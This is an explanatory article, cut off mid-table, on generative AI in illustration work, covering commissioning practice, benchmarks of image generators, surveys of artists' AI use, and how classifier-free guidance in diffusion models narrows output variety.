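# Generative AI in illustration and creative work: where it is strong, and whether it makes work average

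## What image and text generators are, and what illustrators are paid for

Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures, sound or video on request. Illustrators and other creative workers mostly use language models, which write text, and image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. Both came into wide public use in 2022, and both can now produce competent work in seconds. Critics say the results tend towards the typical, so that pictures and prose made by different people become more alike. Judging that complaint requires some knowledge of how the programs produce their output and what clients pay for when they hire a human illustrator.

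### How a generative model works

A generative model is a program trained on many existing works, called its training data, to produce new text or images on request. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* introduces training with a simple model that predicts a firm's sales from its advertising budget, using a formula with two adjustable numbers. The first guess might be that sales equal 2 times the budget plus 5,000. Training compares the guess with past records, measures the error, adjusts both numbers slightly, and repeats. Eventually the formula might be 50 times the budget plus 7,500. A modern generative model is trained the same way, but with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights.

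A language model predicts the next token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Training on the sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England" raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". Training on a Lemony Snicket novel that contains "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book" raises the probability of "sights" instead. After enough of these adjustments, the model can give a probability for every token that might come next. To write, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

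The picking step is called sampling. It draws one output at random from the many a model could give, and draws likelier outputs more often. If the model gives "people" a probability of 40 per cent and "sights" 1 per cent, then over a thousand draws "people" will turn up about 400 times and "sights" about ten. Google's glossary of generative AI describes a setting called temperature that raises or lowers this randomness, and suggests raising it for creative work.

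An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions, some written by people and some by other programs. The developer of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, told the Copyright Office that its training data contained two billion such pairs. Most image generators today are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes diffusion as the dominant method, alongside generators that predict a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words. Some programs now generate both text and pictures. OpenAI, for example, built image generation directly into GPT-4o in March 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025).

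A generator's training data limits what it can produce. The Copyright Office points out that a model trained mainly on outdoor scenes would probably do badly with posters, cartoons or quilt designs. Developers also discard much of the material they collect. The builders of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images, rejected about 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates, including small images and those whose captions were short or did not match the picture. LAION also offers a smaller "aesthetic" set, chosen by a program that estimated how attractive each image was. Generators therefore learn from a selection of images, partly shaped by somebody's idea of a good picture.

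A prompt is the written or visual instruction that a person gives a generative model. The sample prompt in OpenAI's *Image generation* guide is for a children's-book drawing of a vet listening to a baby otter's heartbeat. If a user requests several images from that prompt, they will differ, because each is a separate random sample. The law firm Mintz (2025) quotes the Copyright Office as saying that with many popular systems, results vary from request to request "even with an identical prompt". They may also include things the user didn't request and omit things the user did. Image generators also have a control called guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety.

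Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of works. In Google's example, an image model first trains on everything in Wikimedia Commons, a huge public picture library, and then on pictures of orcas, so that it becomes good at orcas. The second round typically needs only hundreds or thousands of examples. People have also fine-tuned image models on photographs of their own pet, to put the animal into new scenes. One illustrator's portfolio would work just as well.

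An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, and similar works get similar lists. Google Cloud's *Generative AI glossary* describes how search systems use embeddings. The system turns a question into an embedding, compares it with the embeddings of stored documents and fetches the closest. Researchers can use the same comparison to measure how alike the pictures in a large set are.

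### What happens in a commission

A client who hires an illustrator buys a process as well as a picture, and that process starts with a brief. *A Guide to Commissioning Illustration*, from the agency Dutch Uncle, lists what a brief should include: the picture's purpose, its audience, where it will appear and for how long, the format, deadline and budget, and what the picture has to convey. The brief sets out the conditions the image must meet and, the guide concludes, "is not a description of the image". By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises users to describe the image itself, including its subject, composition, style and constraints. An illustrator's client can leave most of these decisions to the illustrator.

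Research comes next, and the amount depends on the subject. Creative Bloq's *8 expert ways to commission better illustration* recommends finding someone with first-hand experience when a picture draws on a particular culture's heritage. It describes the mood board, a collage of reference images, as a loose starting point that may settle only the colours.

The next step is rough sketches. Teaching slides from City Tech (2018), a New York college, describe the thumbnail, a small drawing in which the illustrator works out concept and composition before starting the final piece, and stress the importance of multiple solutions. The number of sketches the client sees varies widely. AIGA's *Use of Illustration* (2009), a chapter of the American design association's guide to professional practice, gives one submitted sketch as the norm unless the parties agree otherwise. The illustrator Bob Marshall,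 in *A brief guide to commissioning my work*, sets no limit on early drafts and says this stage is usually the most challenging. Some of his drafts go to historical consultants as well as to the client.

The client now chooses a direction. *Frequently asked questions*, from another agency, IllustrationX, describes the roughs as the client's chance to steer the work before final art begins. The illustrator then makes the final art. Dutch Uncle's estimates for this stage range from overnight, for some magazine and newspaper work, to several weeks, for a film poster or a detailed map.

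AIGA divides revisions, which can come at the sketch stage or later, into corrections and changes. Corrections are small adjustments to the agreed concept, while changes are new ideas that the parties negotiate separately. The *Illustrator Commissioner Agreement* of the Association of Illustrators (AOI), a British trade body, sets what a client owes for cancelling at each stage: 25 per cent of the fee before the roughs, 33 per cent while the illustrator is amending them, and the whole fee at final artwork. A client who finds the final artwork unsatisfactory can reject it and pay 60 per cent. Since a client can owe a quarter of the fee before any roughs exist, the fee cannot be for the finished image alone.

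Clients usually receive a licence to use an illustration. Illustrators generally keep the copyright and permit a defined use, for a defined time, in a defined territory, according to the British Copyright Council's *Illustrations*. Dutch Uncle compares this to renting a house. In Creative Boom's *Top illustration agencies share their tips on negotiating contracts*, Clara Marcus of the Jacky Winter Group says that region, duration, media and exclusivity determine a licence. Jon Cockley of Handsome Frank gives the example of a book cover his agency licensed for the British hardcover only. The book did well, and the illustrator collected further fees for the paperback and audiobook, then for the American, German, Spanish and Polish markets. Marcus suggests charging 150 to 200 per cent of the creation fee for unlimited use, and 250 to 400 per cent for the copyright itself.

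Few illustrators charge by the day. Of the 342 survey respondents who gave their usual pricing method in Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026*, 174 charge a project fee, 96 use a mixture, 41 charge a day rate and 31 price mainly on licensing. One respondent explained that clients are "paying for the artworks, not someone's time to do it".

Clients are also paying for a style. AIGA holds that a buyer gets both the rights to a picture and the benefit of the years the illustrator spent developing an individual style, which it considers the core of what the illustrator sells. But according to the British Copyright Council, British copyright protects only the particular image, not the idea behind it or the style, however distinctive. Illustrators therefore have to rely partly on contracts to protect their style. Marcus warns them about clauses that allow "derivative use", since a client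 could rely on one to train a model on the delivered artwork.

### Stock images

Stock illustrations are made before there is a buyer. An illustrator or agency offers them in a catalogue, and any number of customers can license the same image. IllustrationX sends clients who are short of time and money to a stock site with thousands of pictures ready to use. Legally, stock often differs from commissioned work only in the type of licence. In Creative Lives in Progress' *What is copyright?* (2022), Rachel Hill, then the AOI's chief executive, explains that an exclusive licence lets only one client use the image while the licence lasts, while a non-exclusive licence lets several use it at once.

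AIGA says the fee for a picture should depend on its use and exclusivity, whether or not the picture already exists, and rejects the common belief that stock is cheaper because it is stock. It warns that a buyer may not know how widely a stock image is already in circulation, and that much royalty-free work is imitative. Illustrators, including Brad Holland, helped write AIGA's chapter and had an interest in steering clients towards commissions. The point about circulation still holds, because a company that puts a popular stock picture on its packaging may find the same picture on another company's.

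A generated image is made to order, like a commission, but is quick and cheap, like a stock image. The buyer probably has the only copy of that exact file, but another customer who types the same words could get something very close to it.

### A lighthouse in a storm

Suppose a client needs a picture of "a lighthouse in a storm" for the cover of a book of sea stories. An illustrator would ask what happens in the stories, and might then sketch the keeper's hand against a rattling window, or the beam sweeping over a ship's deck with the tower out of frame. The client could also type the five words into an image generator and have four pictures within a minute or so. The best of them might show a white tower on a rock, with its lamp lit and a wave breaking at its foot.

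Whether an illustration is good depends on the picture itself and the job it has to do. The client can judge this by looking at the drawing, the light and the space left for the title. It makes little difference to the craft if someone else has a similar picture.

A client cannot tell from one cover whether a thousand such results would look alike. Somebody would have to collect the thousand and compare them. If nearly all showed a white tower and a breaking wave, the set would be uniform, even if each picture would make a handsome cover. Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of a whole set of works, whatever the quality of each. It can do harm that no individual client notices, because each publisher can be happy with its own cover while the covers on a shop table look alike.

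People disagree about whether any of the thousand lighthouse pictures is original, and also about what that question means. One of them might differ greatly from every earlier lighthouse picture, and a researcher could measure that difference, which is usually called novelty. Originality also requires that the novelty can be credited to someone or something as its source. The candidates include the client who typed five words, the model, the company that trained it, and the painters and photographers whose lighthouse pictures were in the training data. Google's glossary settles the question by definition, listing "original" among the properties of what generative models produce.

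A set of pictures can be good, varied or the maker's own without being the other two, and this was true long before image generators. If a thousand seven-year-olds drew a lighthouse, the drawings would vary wildly and hardly any would do for a book cover, but few people would deny that each was the child's own. A skilled painter who has supplied one harbour gift shop for thirty years might make good pictures that look very much alike.

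Much of the argument over AI and creative work depends on the word "average", which has two meanings. It can mean middling in quality, like the picture in the middle when all lighthouse pictures are ranked from worst to best. It can also mean typical, and a generator's output is typical when it is close to what is most common in the training data for that request. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 stormy lighthouses in the training data show a white tower and a wave, and that professional photographers took most of those 600. A generator that returned the white tower every time would be as average as possible in the second sense. Its pictures could still be far better than most people could make, because most of the common examples were professional work. A clumsy amateur sketch of the storm from inside the lamp room would be unusual and poor.

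So the charge that AI "makes work average" contains two claims, that the work is mediocre and that it is typical, and they need different evidence. High marks from a panel of judges would count against the first claim but not the second. A thousand near-identical towers would support the second, even if every one were well made.

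## Which illustration tasks the tools do well

Mediocrity is the easier of the two complaints to check, because people can rate pictures one at a time. The ratings have risen fast. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators scored 18 image generators from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT Image 1, released in April 2025, averaged 5.25, and GPT Image 2, released a year later, averaged 9.10. The benchmark shares its name with Alibaba's Qwen models, but the best of those came fifth with 6.99, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the scores. A high average doesn't show which tasks in a commission a generator can do.

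### The leading tools in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks 165 generators, released up to September 2026, by public vote. Voters compare two pictures without knowing which generator made them and pick the one they prefer. Artificial Analysis turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side would beat the other. The best entry from each of the seven highest-placed developers looks like this:

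| Image generator | Developer | Rating | Price per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1195 | $0.211 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 1153 | $0.060 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | 1148 | $0.039 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 1124 | $0.067 |
| Muse Image | Meta | 1112 | $0.010 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | Alibaba | 1088 | $0.040 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | 1079 | $0.090 |

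On the usual Elo scale, voters would choose a GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst picture over one from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 generator, about 98 times in 100. They would choose it over one from Muse Image, which costs a twentieth as much, only about 62 times in 100. The gap between the leaders is small compared with the progress of the last four years. The order also changes within weeks. OpenAI released a newer generator on 4 November, too late for this list. In *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), OpenAI promises 50 per cent faster image generation and more precise editing, and puts its total output at 4 billion images a week.

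These votes compare generators with each other. No human illustrator takes part, and the voters have no client to satisfy.

### Ideas, mood boards and variants

The tools' great advantage at the ideas stage of a commission is that each extra picture costs almost nothing. Forty rough versions of the lighthouse cover would cost 40 cents with Muse Image, or about $8.40 with GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst. OpenAI's newest generator can make a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. An illustrator following AIGA's norm submits one sketch. A client who can't say what they want until they see it may well prefer the forty, and could put some of them straight onto a mood board. Mistakes such as a second door on the tower don't matter at this stage because the rough versions won't be printed.

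Many creative workers like the tools for brainstorming. Adobe's *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,433 people in the United States and Britain. Among the American professionals, 84.8 per cent felt positive about AI's effect on brainstorming, the highest figure for any task, and 81.7 per cent thought AI was now skilled enough for it. One art director described using AI for storyboards and mock-ups, though a house rule still bans AI-generated people from final advertisements. A film director said the tools appeal because clients now want pitches in two or three days.

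Adobe sells image generators, and these figures measure opinion. The company expressly makes no judgement on whether work done with AI is better or worse than work done without it. One creative director it interviewed has a team that brainstorms for a client before giving the brief to an AI model. If the model comes up with any of the same ideas, the team starts again, because it assumes other people will have them too.

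### A finished design from an open brief

In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a blind contest between image generators and professionals. They started with award-winning designs and inferred the brief each might have answered. A hundred briefs came from winners of 100 Beste Plakate, a poster competition for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 303 came from the ADC Annual Awards, in 20 categories that include packaging, books and illustration. Each brief gave the subject and purpose but generally left composition, colour and typography open. Six generators each made one picture per brief. An AI model then scored every picture, including the prizewinners, from 0 to 10 on five criteria, without being told where each came from.

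On the posters, all six generators beat the prizewinners for visual organisation, which covers composition, spacing and the order in which the eye takes things in. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst averaged 8.1 against the prizewinners' 7.0. All six scored lower on creative originality, meaning how distinctive and well developed the central idea is. Sunburst averaged 6.4 against 7.7. On the overall mark, which combined the five criteria with extra weight on originality, Sunburst beat the prizewinning poster on 23 briefs, tied on 11 and lost on 66. It came closer in the ADC categories, with 122 wins, 18 ties and 163 losses. The paper's one illustration example is a magazine spread about companies that keep up their employee benefits. The published illustration scored 78.5 out of 100 and five of the generators scored between 72 and 77.

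The sixth, ArtArk, scored 87 on that spread and was the only generator to beat the prizewinners on average. It shares its name with the GitHub account where the researchers publish their code, which is a reason to be cautious about its lead.

The AI judge's scores may also be unreliable. One brief asked for a poster announcing a collective swim in Vienna's Danube Canal. The judge ranked the prizewinner last of the seven entries, with 67 points, although the competition had picked it as one of the hundred best posters of the year. The poster may have been unclear, or the judge may score tidy layouts higher than strange ones, in which case the generators' lead on organisation partly reflects that bias. The originality result is harder to dismiss this way, because a bias towards tidy, readable pictures should help the generators, and the judge still put all six behind on ideas.

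### Lettering

The best tools can now render short lettering correctly. IMG.LY's *AI text rendering* reports that 11 of 26 generators reproduced every string correctly when asked to include exact wording in their pictures. The others mostly dropped words or added stray characters and punctuation, with few misspellings. In Everypixel's *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark* (2026), four reviewers passed every use case that involved text, including small Arabic and Cyrillic lettering, though they looked at only 34 pictures. Both companies are vendors in this market.

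The tools do less well with long passages of text. Google's own description of Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), lists small text, long paragraphs and full pages among the model's weaknesses. It is therefore reasonable to ask for a cover title, but not for the blurb on the back. IMG.LY, which sells editing software, adds that correcting one wrong character in a generated headline means making the whole picture again. A designer can avoid the problem by leaving the space blank and setting the title in layout software.

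### Backgrounds, retouching and compositing

Some of the heaviest use of the tools is in cleaning up and combining existing pictures. Among the American photo professionals in Adobe's survey, 57.6 per cent made substantial use of generative AI to remove background distractions, 50 per cent used it for compositing (joining several images into one), and 45.1 per cent used it to adjust colour and tone. Only 8.1 per cent used it when setting up cameras and lights. The respondents were photographers, not illustrators, and Adobe counted how often they use the tools without testing the results. Still, professionals don't usually keep using a tool if they have to redo its work.

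Generators tend to produce typical images, which can be dull on a cover but work well for retouching and much background painting. If a photographer removes a lamppost from in front of a brick wall, the gap should be filled with the most ordinary brick wall possible. Similarly, the sky behind a figure in a picture book often only has to be a plausible evening sky.

The tools do less well when a picture has to fit into a production process. IMG.LY's *Benchmark GenAI image models* reports that 23 of 26 generators failed to produce a picture with a transparent background, which sticker and merchandise printing requires. Everypixel's reviewers found GPT Image 2 weak on crowd scenes and pixel-exact layouts.

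### Editing by instruction

Most current generators can also edit a picture from an instruction such as "make the coat red". In Google DeepMind's side-by-side human comparisons, Nano Banana 2 scored 1047 for general editing, against 913 for the first Nano Banana, released six months earlier. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, evaluators would have preferred the newer model's edit about two times in three. Google reports that the newer model still sometimes confused left and right. It also reports that if a user drew on the picture to show where a change should go, the model might follow only part of the instruction and leave the pen marks in the result.

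When a client wants a coat recoloured, a generator may also redraw parts of the picture that the client liked, such as the face, which an illustrator would leave alone. IMG.LY therefore recommends fixing such details by hand. OpenAI advertises better consistency over successive edits in Images 2.6, which suggests that its customers had noticed the problem too.

### The same character across a sequence

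A picture book or comic needs its characters to look the same on every page. IMG.LY's *AI cannot hold a character across scenes yet* tested 26 generators on this. Each generator worked from one detailed description of a character and drew that character in three scenes, three times each. IMG.LY scored each generator's nine pictures against a checklist of hair, clothing, accessories and props. Seedream 5.0 Pro came first with 4.86 out of 5, and GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst scored 4.72.

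These scores are high, but the test has problems that could make them too high or too low. Thirteen generators tied at exactly 3.75, which suggests a coarse checklist. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, scored almost as high, at 3.47, although it ranks last of 165 generators in the public vote, so the checklist evidently misses much of what people see. The generators also worked only from a written description. Users can often supply a reference picture of the character, which should help, although Google acknowledges that Nano Banana 2 doesn't always keep a character consistent with the picture.

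IMG.LY advises generating the character once, cutting the figure out and pasting it into each new scene. This works for a mascot, but less well for a child whose pose and expression change from page to page.

### Exact compliance with a brief

Generators do worst when a picture must satisfy several precise conditions at once. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote 801 such prompts with the help of AI for *GenOlympiad*. One is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and another is for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. A program checked each picture by marking the relevant objects, such as by drawing a line along the compass needle, and measuring. The program agreed with human checkers on 95.3 per cent of 365 questions.

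The best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, met every condition on 23.9 per cent of the prompts. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst did so on 14.9 per cent, although the public prefers its pictures. On the prompts that tested consistency within a picture, such as a character's hat and rings across the panels of a comic, Nano Banana Pro passed 24.4 per cent and Sunburst 9.8 per cent. Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the figures are a poor guide to how the tools would handle an ordinary cover. They do matter to medical and historical illustrators, whose clients may reject a picture over a single wrong detail.

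In a further experiment, a language model rewrote each prompt before it went to Sunburst. The share of prompts that Sunburst fully satisfied rose from 14.9 to 33 per cent. On prompts that needed a hidden calculation, like the dice, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8 per cent, but on spatial problems it fell slightly. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what the picture should contain, which a program that is good at arithmetic can do first. In another experiment, language models wrote computer code that drew the picture. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 40.5 per cent of the prompts, but another AI model gave its pictures 4.61 out of 10 for looks, against 5.51 for Sunburst's.

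Image generators often miss a company's brand colours, which its brand book specifies by code. IMG.LY's *Why AI image models miss your brand colors* compared the colours that 26 generators produced with the codes they had been given. The best scored 4.11 out of 5, and 16 scored below 3. A designer can type the code into any drawing program and get the exact colour every time.

### Who uses the tools

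Surveys differ widely on how many artists use AI. Gallup's surveys cover all artistic occupations, from composers to dancers. Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* reports that roughly one in four of these workers use AI frequently, compared with about one in five workers overall, and that they are more likely than other workers to use it to generate ideas. Adobe found large majorities in favour of using AI for brainstorming, and heavy use in photo finishing.

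Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Of these artists, 85 per cent never use generative AI of any kind in their work, 88 per cent never use image generators, and 99 per cent dislike the technology. The few who use it mention finding marketing keywords, transcribing meetings, and filling or extending pictures in Photoshop.

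Differences in wording can't explain this gap. Gallup's quarter counts only frequent users, yet it is larger than the 15 per cent in the survey by Jiang and colleagues who ever use AI at work. The researchers must have reached different people, and the way Jiang recruited respondents is a fairly clear reason. Jiang, a professional illustrator as well as a researcher, found 343 of the 378 by asking artists in the same social network to share the survey on Bluesky, Discord, Instagram and similar sites. The other 35 came through trusted artists and flyers at a convention. Nobody was paid, and the invitation described a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which would appeal most to people with a grievance. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias, but they checked portfolios or relied on personal contacts, so the respondents were probably real professionals.

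Adobe's survey leans the other way. Adobe hid its name from respondents, which gave them one less reason to flatter it. But 827 of the 1,433 respondents were "creators", a group that includes hobbyists, and the professionals included designers, photographers and video editors as well as illustrators. Neither survey gives a usage rate for illustrators in general, and the 85 per cent figure is best read as describing one large and strongly opposed community.

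An illustrator's use of these tools seems to depend a good deal on who is paying. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, artists whose superiors encouraged AI tended to have formal jobs, while those whose clients discouraged it were mostly freelancers or dealt with the public. One illustrator wrote that publishers forbid it and advertisers are less strict. Another called being caught with AI art "a death sentence" in any serious field, which would also give some users a reason to hide their use of it. Adobe's count of American job advertisements shows a similar divide. In April 2026, 18 per cent of those from medium-sized and large companies required AI skills, against 8 per cent of those from small businesses.

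Artists who refuse to use the tools can still encounter their output in a commission. Forty-five per cent of the artists who responded to Jiang and colleagues come across AI-generated images in their work every day. Some clients send these images as the starting point for a job, much as they once sent mood boards.

### What the strong tasks have in common

Generators do well at tasks where a competent, conventional result is enough and a person can tell at a glance whether it is any good. Examples are generating rough ideas, evening skies, short titles and patches of brick wall. Quick checking matters because generators are unreliable but cheap, so people can make many images and pick a good one. If each picture of a lighthouse has a one in four chance of being usable, a client who asks for sixteen has about a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one, and can find it in seconds.

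The tools do worse when the pictures have to agree with each other. If each page of a 24-page picture book has a 95 per cent chance of showing the child correctly, the chance that all 24 are right at the first attempt is about 29 per cent, and somebody has to compare the pages closely to find the wrong ones. The picture of 23 dice is harder still, because most attempts will fail and checking each one means counting the dice and adding them up.

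The first condition is why the generators could lead on poster layout but trail on ideas. David Patton, chief executive of the British design organisation D&AD, writes in its *AI & Creativity Report 2026* that AI "has raised the floor". That helps a small publisher who would otherwise have used a stock photograph. But a client who picks from sixteen lighthouse pictures at a glance will probably choose the one that already looks like a book cover.

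## How a prompt becomes a picture, and why guidance favours the typical

The range of lighthouse pictures narrows before the client picks one, partly because of guidance, a setting that developers turn up on purpose. Knowing how a diffusion model turns random noise into a picture helps explain why guidance has this effect.

### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from pictures. A program takes a captioned picture, mixes in random noise, and has the model predict the clean picture from the noisy version and the caption. The noise ranges from a faint grain to near-total static.

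*The geometry of diffusion guidance* (Dieleman, 2023) describes how a program makes a new picture from pure noise. The starting canvas is a list of random numbers, one for each of the three colours in each pixel, so an image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 of them. The model predicts the finished picture from the canvas and the prompt. The program then moves the canvas a small way towards that prediction, and some versions also add a little fresh noise. The model predicts again from the slightly cleaner canvas, and the process repeats. The experiments in *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) used 28 or 30 of these steps for two versions of FLUX, a family of image generators.

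For the prompt "a lighthouse in a storm", the model's first prediction would be a smear, perhaps grey above and darker below. Pure noise carries almost no information about the final picture, so the model's best estimate is roughly the average of everything that fits the prompt. Ten steps later the canvas might have a pale vertical patch left of centre, and the model would predict a tower there. The bricks and spray come last. The program has to work in small steps because the noise hides fine detail, which the model can't fill in all at once.

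### Why the result is not an average

Although the first prediction is an average, the finished picture is not. Suppose half the portraits in the training data face left and half face right. Their pixel average is a blur with two faint noses, but the model draws a face that looks one way or the other.

The arithmetic is easier if each portrait is a single number, −3 for left-facing and +3 for right-facing, which puts the blur at 0. Suppose the canvas is at 0.5. If it is nearly all noise, with the portrait at a tenth of its full strength, 0.5 is only weak evidence for a right-facing portrait, and the best prediction is about 0.45, still close to the blur. If the portrait is at half strength, the same 0.5 is much stronger evidence, and the best prediction is about 2.3. Each small step to the right moves the next prediction further right, so the canvas ends up at 3. A canvas that starts below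 0 ends up at −3. Only a canvas that starts at exactly 0 would stay on the blur, and random noise almost never starts there.

Over a thousand attempts, about 500 portraits would face each way. More generally, a perfectly trained diffusion model would produce each kind of picture as often as it occurs in the training data for that prompt. If 600 of every 1,000 stormy lighthouses in the data show a white tower and a wave, about 600 of every 1,000 new ones would too, and the other 400 or so would show something else.

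### What guidance does at each step

Hardly anyone uses diffusion models this way, because the pictures are poor. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) write in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that ordinary samples from text-to-image models tend to be incoherent and unfaithful to the prompt, "for reasons that are unclear". Karras, Aittala and colleagues suggest in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* that this happens because training heavily penalises a model for leaving out any kind of picture in the data, including rare kinds with too few examples to learn from. The model therefore covers those kinds badly, and some of its samples come out broken.

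Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the standard remedy. During training, the program deletes the caption from a random share of the examples, so that one model learns to predict both with and without a prompt. Deleting 10 or 20 per cent of captions worked about equally well in their tests, and 50 per cent worked worse. When the finished model makes a picture, the program runs it both ways at every step and combines the results:

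v_guided = g × v(with prompt) + (1 − g) × v(without prompt)

Here v is the change the model proposes for the canvas, and g is the strength of the guidance. At g = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at g = 1 the program uses the change the model proposes with the prompt. Above 1, the program amplifies the prompt's effect. Suppose the model would brighten one pixel by 3 units without the prompt and by 5 with it. At g = 3.5, the setting in both FLUX tests, the program brightens it by 3.5 × 5 − 2.5 × 3 = 10. This is the same as multiplying the prompt's difference of 2 by 3.5 and adding the result to the original 3.

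Ho and Salimans used two scores to measure the effect on a model that generates pictures of subjects found in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The Inception score is high when an image-recognition program can easily identify what each picture shows. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, and is low when the two sets are alike.

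| Guidance strength g | Inception score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 53.7 | 1.8 |
| 1.1 | 66.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 170.1 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 260.2 | 26.2 |

A little guidance improved both scores. With more, each picture became easier to recognise, but the set as a whole looked less like real photographs. This was partly because the pictures were less varied and partly because strong guidance oversaturates their colours.

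### Sharpening

The usual explanation for the loss of variety is that guidance raises probabilities to a power. Dieleman (2022), in *Guidance*, derives this from the formula. Suppose a prompt allows two kinds of picture, with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, that are equally common in the training data as a whole. With g = 2, the rule squares the probabilities to get 0.49 and 0.09, then rescales them to add up to 1, which gives a split of about 84 to 16. The split is about 93 to 7 with g = 3, and about 95 to 5 with g = 3.5.

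The condition about the training data as a whole matters because the rule doesn't simply favour common pictures. It takes the probability that a picture goes with the prompt and raises it to the power g. Suppose someone who saw only the white tower with a breaking wave would guess the caption "a lighthouse in a storm" 60 per cent of the time, and someone who saw only the illustrator's idea, the keeper's hand against a rattling window, would guess it 20 per cent of the time. If the two pictures are otherwise equally common, an unguided model would draw the tower three times as often as the hand, and a model guided at g = 3 would draw it 27 times as often.

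Guidance therefore favours pictures that show their subject plainly. Much good illustration treats its subject indirectly, which makes the caption harder to infer from the picture. This may partly explain why the generators in *DesignTaste* beat prizewinning designers on layout but trailed them on ideas, although the paper did not test guidance.

### Where the power rule breaks down

Researchers still use the rule as an approximation. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), for example, includes a version of it and concludes that guidance systematically suppresses the less common kinds of picture. But Bradley and Nakkiran proved that the rule isn't exact. The program applies guidance at every step, to canvases that still contain noise, and sharpening a noisy set of pictures and then removing the noise doesn't give the same result as sharpening the clean set.

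They worked out a simple case in which the pictures are again single numbers, with a variance of 2 without a prompt and 1 with a prompt. At g = 3 the power rule predicts a variance of 0.5, but their formulas give about 0.39 and 0.25 for the two most common sampling methods. So in this case real guidance narrows the output more than the rule predicts, and the amount depends on the sampling method, a technical choice that most users never see.

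Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, found the exact correction to the power rule for samplers that add no new noise during sampling. They multiply the rule by a penalty that is largest for pictures whose path from noise passed through places where the predictions with and without the prompt strongly disagreed.

*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) divides image generation into three stages to show when variety is lost. In the early stage, when each canvas is mostly noise, guidance moves it faster towards the weighted average of all the pictures that fit the prompt, which lies nearest the most common kind. In the middle stage, each canvas settles into one kind of picture. Guidance has little effect on which kind, but most canvases have already drifted to where they will settle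 into the most common one. In the last stage, guidance pulls pictures of the same kind closer together, so they lose small differences in pose and texture.

Jin and colleagues tested the early stage with a prompt for a clean bathroom. Strong early guidance gave mostly cool-toned rooms with large windows, while weak early guidance gave more varied layouts and colours. For the last stage, they took one partly generated picture of a futuristic city, made slightly different copies of it, and finished them under weak or strong guidance. With strong late guidance, the finished pictures differed from each other about a quarter as much as with weak guidance, and the flying cars were nearly identical.

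One of their results fits less well. When they raised the guidance strength from 3 to 9, colour saturation doubled but their overall diversity score barely changed, from 1.07 to 1.08. The garish colours may have inflated the score. At a strength of 9, reducing guidance at the start and end raised the score to 1.22, as their theory predicts.

In *Initialization is Half the Battle*, Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026) drew ten starting canvases for each of 1,000 prompts and measured the gap at the first step between the predictions made with and without the prompt. Where the gap was larger, the ten finished pictures tended to be more alike. The correlation between the gap and the pictures' variety was a moderate −0.4, so the strength of the prompt's pull explains some of the sameness but far from all of it.

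### Pfrommer and colleagues on mode collapse

The fullest account of how guidance produces sameness is *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the observation that image generators do much worse without a prompt. Its mathematical model therefore treats the prediction without a prompt as crude, a single bell curve, and the prediction with a prompt as several bell curves, one for each kind of picture. The peak of each of these curves is called a mode, hence "mode collapse". All the peaks are equally far from the centre of the crude curve.

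These simplifications give an exact formula for what guidance does. The simplest case has two equal peaks, at −3 and +3, like the left- and right-facing portraits, and the crude curve is centred on 0. The formula predicts two effects.

The first is exaggeration. Guidance multiplies each peak's distance from the centre by g, so whatever sets one kind of picture apart becomes more pronounced. If pictures of foxes in snow are redder than the average picture, strongly guided ones are redder still.

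The second is crowding. The exaggerated peaks would appear in full only if the starting noise were also more spread out, with g times its usual variance. The program starts from ordinary noise, so it rarely reaches their outer parts. Samples crowd towards the picture that would grow from a canvas of zeros, meaning no noise at all. For the two-peaked case, the formula puts the right-hand samples here:

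| Guidance strength g | Centre of the exaggerated peak | Median of the right-hand samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 30 | 27.0 |
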